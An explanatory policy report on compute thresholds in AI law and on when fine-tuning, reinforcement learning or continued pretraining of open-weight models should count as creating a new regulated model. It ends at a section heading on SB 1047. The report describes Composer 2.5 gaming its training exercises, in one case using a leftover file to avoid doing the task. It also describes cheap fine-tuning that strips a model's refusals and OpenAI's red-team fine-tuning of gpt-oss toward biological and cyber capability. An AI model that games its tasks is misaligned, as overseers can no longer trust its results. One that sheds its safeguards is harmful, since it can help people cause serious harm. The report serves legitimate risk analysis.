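# Fine-tuning open models above a compute threshold: when further training creates a newly regulated model

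## Compute thresholds, open weights and the question of further training

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law applies to an AI model or its developer. The European Union, California and New York use such thresholds to identify the few models that lawmakers think could cause serious harm. The thresholds apply to training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), or calculations on numbers with a fractional part.

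Such laws are simplest to apply when one company trains a model and keeps it on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

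Further training often costs a tiny fraction as much as the original training, but it can still change a model's behavior considerably. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when a modified copy becomes a new model with legal duties, and who must fulfill them.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token in the training data the model predicts what comes next. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. Making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. Hence the standard estimate:

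training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models the estimate uses the active parameters and ignores the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens:

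6 × (4.9×10^10) × (3.3×10^13) ≈ 9.7×10^24 operations

This is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the formula is not accurate to within 3%. It leaves out, for example, the operations that relate tokens to one another, which take a lot of compute when texts are long, and everything DeepSeek did to the model after the main training run. Nobody can tell from these figures alone whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the threshold.

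A second method calculates training compute from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which completes about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The total is this weekly figure multiplied by the number of chips and the number of weeks, less an allowance for chips running below their rated speed.

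If a developer publishes neither the size of the model nor the hardware, outsiders can only infer the training compute from how well the model performs. Epoch AI does this by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested the method on known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5×10^25 FLOP, while the true figure was 7.9×10^24.

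### Why laws use it, and which laws do

The case for training compute rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute spent on a model's main training run and the model's error in predicting text. Lower error tends to go with greater ability, and many abilities, such as finding flaws in software, can do harm as well as good. Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the amount used without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a threshold also tends to spare small companies.

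Some proponents of compute thresholds propose using compute as an "initial filter" to identify which models regulators should look at, then using closer tests to determine what precautions each model needs. They do not claim that compute measures danger. One reason for caution is that training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148. Yet Epoch estimates that training took 2.1×10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5.8×10^24 for Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5.

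Two thresholds matter for what follows. At 10^25 operations:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

At 10^26 operations:

- US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on their training and safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
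- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined this figure with a training cost of more than $100 million.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses it to define a "frontier model".
- New York's RAISE Act also uses it to define a frontier model.

### Ways of changing a trained model

Pretraining is the long first training run, on a large and varied body of data. Continued pretraining resumes the same kind of learning with new data, sometimes on a large scale. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company then made Kimi K2.5 by training the same model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so the formula gives 3.0×10^24 operations for the original run and 5.9×10^24 for both together, close to Epoch's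 estimate.

Fine-tuning is usually much smaller than pretraining. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines it as further training after pretraining, typically on a much smaller dataset and often to elicit specific capabilities. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical questions paired with good answers. Someone else might fine-tune it on examples of complying with dangerous requests, so that it stops refusing them.

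Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Companies use it heavily to improve models at mathematics, programming and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, so the formula above does not properly cover reinforcement learning.

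Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". It does not copy the teacher's weights, so a company can distil a model it cannot download if it can collect enough of that model's outputs.

Developers often use several of these methods on one model. For example, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to turn its V4 base model into specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. It then used distillation to train a single model on what the specialist models had learned.

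A model's performance can also improve without any change to its weights. The simplest way is to give the model a search engine or another tool. Williams and colleagues also describe scaffolding, which means writing programs that organise the model's reasoning or pass information between several copies of it. Another technique generates several solutions to a problem and selects the best. When these methods involve no training, they add nothing to training compute and so cannot push a model over a training compute threshold. "Further training" here means any training that changes the weights of an already trained model, whether by continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

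Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute toward a model's total. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, so there is no comparable evidence about what a given amount of fine-tuning compute will do. They also point out that people fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so its compute would have to be measured again each time. Finally, they argue that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, usually around 1% of pretraining compute and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. By contrast, a recital to the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total when they happen before deployment and are meant to improve the model.

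The argument from size may still hold for ordinary fine-tuning, but it is weaker than it used to be. Moonshot roughly doubled the training compute used for Kimi K2 when it made Kimi K2.5. Moonshot was extending its own model, but another company could have done the same because the weights were public.

### Which open-weight models have crossed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, open and closed, that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Four well-known models on the list have downloadable weights. The table lists them with some later open-weight models.

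| Open-weight model | Developer | Estimated operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0×10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 1.8×10^25 | Epoch AI, high precision |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7×10^24 | Formula, pretraining only |
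| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 5.8×10^24 | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9×10^24 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2×10^24 | Epoch AI |

All of these threshold crossings are estimated. The estimates for Llama and Nemotron are fairly reliable because Epoch could use the parameter count and dataset size. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is weaker because it relies partly on benchmark scores.

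The four models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold all date from 2024. The later models in the table became more capable while staying under it by using a mixture-of-experts design, which activates few of a model's parameters for each token.

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 under a licence that allows people to modify and fine-tune it (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. A model of that size passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly half of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Kimi K3 has therefore very likely crossed the threshold, but this is an inference from its size and from how much data developers usually train on. Reaching 10^26 would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, which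 is much less likely.

No open-weight model is known to have crossed 10^26. The nearest candidate is Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It was the first model of any kind that Epoch AI estimated above that level, and Epoch's figure for it is 4.6×10^26. When xAI released the weights of Grok-2 in August 2025, Musk promised to release those of Grok-3 in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), but xAI does not appear to have released the weights.

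The table undercounts the models in circulation because Epoch does not list variants and fine-tuned versions separately. All the modified copies of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, appear as one entry. If a law treated some of those copies as new models, the number of regulated models could be much larger than the number in the table.

### What a rule has to decide

A rule about further training has to settle both whether the law applies to the modified model and who has the duties. When a company trains a new model from scratch, that company is usually responsible for it. With a modified open-weight model, the duties could fall on at least two parties: the original developer, who trained and released the starting model, or the modifier, who trained it further and whom EU guidance calls a "downstream modifier".

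A law could treat a modified copy as a version of the old model and leave the original developer responsible, treat it as a new model and put every duty on the modifier, or divide the duties between the two. Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only under two conditions. The modification must have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or be sufficiently likely to have done so, and putting duties on the modifier must meaningfully reduce that risk. The first condition can be met without the second, because a modifier may lack the information or skill to make the model safe again.

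Open weights make it harder to decide who should be responsible for a fine-tuned model. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and turn customers away. After it publishes the weights, it will generally not know who is training the model or for what purpose. The modifier has full access to the weights, so they may be better able to test the result than someone working through a company's interface.

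Whatever criterion lawmakers choose for bringing modifiers within a law, Williams and colleagues want it to have four qualities:

- It should be a good proxy for risk. The modifications it catches should be the ones that make harm more likely.
- It should be easy to measure, preferably from facts that the modifier already has.
- It should be difficult to game, for example by splitting one training run into several smaller ones.
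- It should not be overly inclusive. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 in early 2025. Many of these seemed to be modified versions of other models, and few can have needed a regulator's attention.

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it may be a poor measure of risk. Williams and colleagues contrast specific criteria like this with general ones, such as having "reason to believe" that a modification is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. General criteria follow risk more closely and should need less updating as techniques change, but they leave more people unsure whether the law applies to them.

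A specific criterion could be based on the compute used for the modification, the size of the modifier's company, the compute used to train the original model, what the modified model can do, or what the original developer permits.

### Four cases

The following invented cases let readers compare rules on the same facts. Three of them start from Model M, an open-weight model whose original developer spent $150 million on 2×10^26 operations. That is $0.75 per 10^18 operations, and further training is assumed to cost the same in all the cases.

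In Case 1, someone spends $75 to train M for a further 10^20 operations, which removes its refusals. The model has learned little new, but it now answers requests its developer had trained it to refuse.

In Case 2, a company spends $3 million on reinforcement learning that uses 4×10^24 operations, or 2% of M's original compute. This training makes M a much better agent.

In Case 3, a company carries out 6×10^25 operations of continued pretraining, 30% of the original compute, for $45 million.

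Case 4 begins with a different open-weight model, which took only 6×10^24 operations to train. A company adds 1.8×10^25 operations of further training, three times as many as the original developer used. At M's price per operation, this costs $13.5 million.

| | Original compute | Added compute | Added as share of original | Cost of added compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2×10^26 | 10^20 | 0.00005% | $75 | 2.000001×10^26 |
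| Case 2 | 2×10^26 | 4×10^24 | 2% | $3 million | 2.04×10^26 |
| Case 3 | 2×10^26 | 6×10^25 | 30% | $45 million | 2.6×10^26 |
| Case 4 | 6×10^24 | 1.8×10^25 | 300% | $13.5 million | 2.4×10^25 |

M is above both thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26, before anyone modifies it. The starting model in Case 4 is below both, and further training raises its total compute above 10^25 but leaves it well below 10^26. In Cases 3 and 4, the added compute alone would exceed 10^25.

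Case 1 uses very little compute by industry standards. A single A100 chip running at its rated speed could perform 10^20 operations in under four days, although a model as large as M would not fit on one chip. If M had been trained on 80 trillion tokens, the formula would give about 40 million tokens for the further training in Case 1.

Something like Case 4, in which the modifier uses more compute than the original developer, is probably already on the market. The software company Cursor builds its Composer coding models on Kimi K2.5, and the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) gives a compute split of one quarter to three quarters. If the larger share is Cursor's own training, the total comes to about 2.3×10^25 operations, almost the same as in Case 4.

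## Why a small amount of further training can change a capable model

Further training can weaken the link between compute and capability on which compute thresholds rely. In Case 2, $3 million of further training turns a $150 million model into a much better agent. The usual explanation goes like this:

1. Pretraining gives a model abilities that it does not reliably show.
2. A small amount of further training can bring those abilities out, or join them into new skills.
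3. The gain is larger when the starting model is stronger.
4. The compute used in the last step is therefore a poor guide to what the resulting model can do.

The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of it counts against them. The argument also covers only abilities, but modifiers can use further training to remove a model's safeguards too, at relatively low cost and with little loss of ability, according to research that Williams and colleagues review.

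### Abilities that a model does not reliably show

Pretraining text includes careless and wrong answers, so a pretrained model has no particular tendency to give the best answer it can.

Experiments with prompts show most clearly that a model can have abilities it doesn't normally use, because changing the prompt leaves the weights alone. If the same model does much better when a question comes in a different form, most of the ability must already have been there. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an example with PaLM, a family of Google language models. Putting a few examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's results on two sets of maths problems by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version without such examples did. A few worked examples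 cannot teach a model much mathematics, so they mainly lead it to use methods it had already learned.

Further training can make a model work step by step by default, without a special prompt. Drawing out an ability that a model already has but does not reliably show is called elicitation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare improvements on different tests. Ten extra points on a mathematics exam may mean more or less than ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement by scaling up the original training. They calculate it in four steps:

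1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the improvement.
2. Measure how well it performs with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A model called Toolformer provides a worked example. Its makers started from GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters whose pretraining took about 1.5×10^22 operations. They then trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and some other tools. This further training covered about 262 million tokens, so the standard formula gives:

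6 × (6×10^9) × (2.62×10^8) ≈ 9.4×10^18 operations

That is about 0.06% of the original compute, which Davidson and colleagues round to 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that took about 3.1×10^23 operations to train:

compute-equivalent gain > (3.1×10^23) / (1.5×10^22) ≈ 20

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, and matching it would have taken a still larger model. The gain was smaller on other tasks. It was more than 7 on another set of questions, and translation did not improve significantly even though Toolformer had a translation tool. Much of the improvement came from the tools, since the calculator did the arithmetic and the model only had to learn when to call it.

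Suppose the further training in Case 2 gives Model M a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on agentic tasks. M's developer would have needed 10^27 operations instead of 2×10^26 to get the same scores by scaling up the original training. At M's price per operation, the additional operations would have cost $600 million, compared with the $3 million the modifier spent.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to techniques that other researchers had published. On at least some tests, most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and several by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning, where a technique involved it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The table lists some of the techniques that change a model's weights.

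| Technique | What the further training does | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Teaches a model to use tools | From 1 (no gain) to more than 20, depending on the task | 0.1% |
| WebGPT | Teaches GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser | More than 13 on one set of questions | 0.01% |
| Self-generated puzzles | Trains a model on programming puzzles that it wrote and solved | More than 22 on a programming test | 0.04% |
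| InstructGPT | Trains GPT-3 on human examples and ratings of good answers | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.3% |
| Orca | Trains a small model on a larger model's explained answers | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Minerva | Trains PaLM on scientific and mathematical text | About 5 on two easier tests, more than 67 on two harder ones | 10% |

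Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took these figures from the papers that introduced each technique. Researchers who introduce a technique have reason to choose tests on which it does well. Two of the comparisons, including the one for Toolformer, are between models from different families, which differ in more than compute.

A modest improvement can also produce a high number if scaling up the original training hardly helps on a test, because matching the improvement that way would take an enormous amount of compute. The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT comes from people's ratings of its answers, and the training aimed to earn good ratings. Davidson and colleagues got one estimate of 1.2 million by fitting a simple trend line to Minerva's results, but they consider some of these fitted values implausibly high.

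The gains are also mostly narrow. More pretraining improves a model at many things, while learning to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains from several techniques aimed at the same task do not simply multiply, because each further technique adds less, but they had too little data to check. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a later attempt to predict how much such techniques would add, concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It recommended experiments on how well the techniques combine, and tests of dangerous abilities instead of an abstract "average task".

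Researchers have measured compute-equivalent gain in controlled experiments on changes to pretraining. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one, in which researchers added algorithmic improvements to a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and worked out how much compute each one saved. Similar experiments on the further training of large open-weight models would be more useful to lawmakers than the 2023 survey. The survey is good evidence that further training that uses little compute can produce large gains on particular tests, but poor evidence of how large those gains would be for a model released today.

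### Whether further training creates new abilities

Some researchers argue that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model can already do. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write that it generally adds little to a model's general capabilities, although it can have a large effect on narrow tasks. They cite two studies. Jain and colleagues studied artificial tasks with precisely defined rules and found that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and typically adds a minimal transformation on top of them. Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of the people and things in a text, and found that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism without fundamentally altering it.

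Both studies examine small, well-defined tasks, where a model's inner workings are easier to follow. They are reasonable evidence about light fine-tuning, but it is less clear that they apply when a company spends as much on further training as the original developer spent on pretraining.

A method called UL2R continues a model's training with a different mixture of training tasks. According to a 2023 report from the research organisation Apollo Research, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, this can drastically improve performance using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

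Researchers can test whether reinforcement learning added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable by having both the base model, from before the further training, and the trained model try each problem many times. If, for example, the base model solves a problem twice in 500 attempts and the trained model solves it 400 times, the training has made an existing ability reliable. If only the trained model ever solves the problem, however often the base model tries, the training has probably added a new ability.

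*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) studied models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on, which suggests that the model had become more reliable but less varied. Six popular reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. In distillation, however, a student model could learn new patterns of reasoning from its teacher.

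A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base could do if the training follows a curriculum, with problems chosen to suit the model's current stage. Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities may therefore depend on which problems the training uses.

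A model can also gain a skill by combining two that it already has. It might be able to read a technical manual and write a short program, yet fail to write a program from what the manual says. Research listed in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that models learn new skills in this way during reinforcement learning. *Composition-RL* (2026) offers some indirect support. It combined existing mathematics problems into harder ones, and models of various sizes learned more from these than from the originals. The paper's explanation is that a combined problem rewards the model for getting the intermediate steps right.

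"Elicitation" and "new ability" are the ends of a range. A skill that combines two existing ones falls between them, and researchers could reasonably classify it as either.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. Playing this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

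At the price used in the four cases, a budget of $1 million buys about 1.3×10^24 operations, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for this model's original training. The study is therefore mainly about what a well-funded modifier could do.

The researchers compared the results with those of three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

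In biology, further training with a web browser and specialised data raised the model's scores substantially, partly by making it more capable and partly by stopping it from refusing to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data specifically for that task.

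Overall, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the other open-weight models. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The researchers used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

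Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for this. The original model had not refused any of the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for agentic work. If the original developer has already brought out most of a model's capabilities, a modifier has less left to bring out.

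OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field. The results contributed to the company's decision to release the original model.

The study has limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The training datasets were fairly small and the tools simple. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and the team did not try adding it back. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison understates what those models could do. And OpenAI was testing its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provides some outside check.

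The result also comes from a single mid-2025 model, and the same training could have a larger effect on a much stronger one, such as Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Composer: heavy further training of an open model

Cursor's Composer models are an example of further training on a much larger scale. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi.

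Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large body of data, most of it code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely copied its own product, where the model could read and edit files, run commands and search the web.

The table compares Composer 2 with its starting model. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, SWE-bench Multilingual covers software problems in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

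| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, the training turned a model well behind the best closed models into one that could compete with them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. But a large gain on this test is not surprising, because Cursor built it from its own engineers' work and trained Composer in much the same setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot AI reports for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, the improvement is at least 10.9 points by either measure, which may be the best single sign of how much the training helped outside Cursor's own environment.

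Cursor also meant the gains to be narrow. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said the model "won't help you do your taxes", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on 20 March 2026, in a post that Dataconomy reproduced, that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from its base, Kimi K2.5. If Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, Cursor's own share was about 1.7×10^25 operations, which alone exceeds the EU's threshold.

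Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company started again from the same version of Kimi K2.5 and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks (exercises generated for training). In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute this time. Build Fast with AI attributes 7.5% to Kimi K2 and the other 7.5% to the training that turned it into Kimi K2.5.

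The two equal shares fit the formula's results for Moonshot's two training runs. On that basis, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9×10^25 operations in total, of which Cursor contributed 3.3×10^25. These figures are rough, partly because it is unclear whether Cursor counted the compute the model used to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning.

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on CursorBench, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. That is only 1.9 points more than Composer 2, though the two scores may not be strictly comparable because Cursor sometimes revises the test. On a combined index of programming tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 scored 63, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their higher settings.

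Composer is an example of heavy further training, with three to six times the compute of the original model. It shows how much a modifier can add to a public model, at least in one field, but not that a modest amount of training would have been enough.

Cursor's results offer some evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Cursor measured both the average result and the best result out of several attempts, and both rose. If the training had only made the model choose its existing solutions more often, the average would have risen, but the best result might have stayed much the same. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. That is plausible, although the base model might have found the same solutions with many more attempts.

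The training also produced behaviour that Cursor did not want. Composer 2.5 sometimes got around an exercise instead of doing it. In one case it used a leftover file to work out part of the code it was supposed to write. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools, but Moonshot AI could hardly have discovered them by testing Kimi K2.5.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more from these techniques. Learning to use a search engine, for example, does little for a model that cannot understand the results. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones.

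Cursor has some evidence that a better starting model leads to a better result. Its researchers gave three copies of a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, different amounts of continued pretraining on code. Each copy then went through a short round of fine-tuning, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also did better after it, though this does not show that they improved by more.

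The pattern has clear exceptions. Orca is a small model trained to imitate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This method requires a stronger teacher, so it cannot improve the strongest models. InstructGPT's training also helped small models a great deal. On three tests, its 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The gpt-oss study adds another exception, since a strong model may have little left to gain if its developer has already trained it thoroughly.

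The third claim in the argument therefore describes only a tendency, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If two models improve by the same amount, the one that started out more capable is still more capable afterward. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that modifying a highly capable model may be more likely to create an unacceptable danger, although a weaker model could also become dangerous after enough improvement.

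The evidence is fairly strong that the amount of added compute is a poor predictor of how much further training will change a model. Toolformer gained a lot on some tests from further training that used less than a thousandth of its original compute. An attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking, planned around a budget in the millions, barely changed its scores. Cursor used three times the base model's compute and got a large gain on one test and possibly almost none on another. What the starting model could do, how thoroughly its developer had already trained it, and what the new training was for would have been more useful for predicting these results.

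The amount of further training still matters. A weak model probably cannot catch up with the leading ones with a few hundred dollars of further training, unless its developer left much of its ability unused. Larger amounts also let a modifier add more knowledge and skills that the original model lacked.

### Whether the difference matters to a regulator

For someone trying to prevent harm, it may not matter much whether training created an ability or only made it reliable. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example by searching public code for weaknesses. Needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to remain unnoticed inside a live system. If further training cut the number to five,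 the model would be much more useful to that intruder, even if it had learned nothing new.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. Most people would call that a new ability, though each step has become only a little more reliable.

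The difference matters more for deciding who could have prevented the harm. The original developer may find a hidden ability before release, so Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available enhancements and treating the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that precautions begin before a model reaches a dangerous level. A developer is much less likely to anticipate an ability that depends on a modifier's own data and a large amount of new training, which matters for any duty to test models before release.

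If bringing out an existing ability takes very little compute, no practical threshold for added compute will catch everyone who does it. A threshold is more likely to catch modifiers who add broad new abilities, since that seems to take more training. Pistillo and Villalobos use similar reasoning when they propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

Their approach looks for new *general* capabilities, but a model can become more dangerous without improving in general. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an AI system that other researchers connected to laboratory robots so that it could synthesise chemicals. A modifier might make a model much better at one such task with very little compute and leave its other abilities almost unchanged.

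## California's SB 1047 and the covered model derivative

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, so it needed a rule for who was responsible when someone else trained one of those models further. Lawmakers changed that rule three times between February and August. The first version made the original developer responsible for every modified copy. Later versions set a threshold for the further training, first as a percentage of the original compute, then as a fixed number of operations, and finally as a fixed number of operations combined with a minimum cost.

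### Definitions in the final bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the form that both houses passed, applied to "covered models". Before 2027 a model could become one in two ways:

- Someone trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
- Someone created it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

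Developers had to calculate both costs from the average market price of cloud compute when training began, so a company with cheap chips of its own could not use its lower costs to stay under the limit. The fine-tuning test is an absolute threshold, with fixed amounts of compute and money regardless of the original model's size.

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative "by exposing it to additional data". This covers continued pretraining and probably reinforcement learning, since the model learns from new tasks and its own attempts at them. The bill also used a broader term, "post-training modification", which meant changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, giving it tools, removing its safeguards or building it into other software.

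A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, subject to some awkward wording about cost
- a copy combined with other software

SB 1047 defined the "developer" as whoever performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by doing enough fine-tuning to create a new one. The company that trained Model M would therefore have been a developer. Someone who modified the model would have become one only by passing both the compute and cost tests. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute would have had no obligations under the bill.

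### Duties toward derivatives

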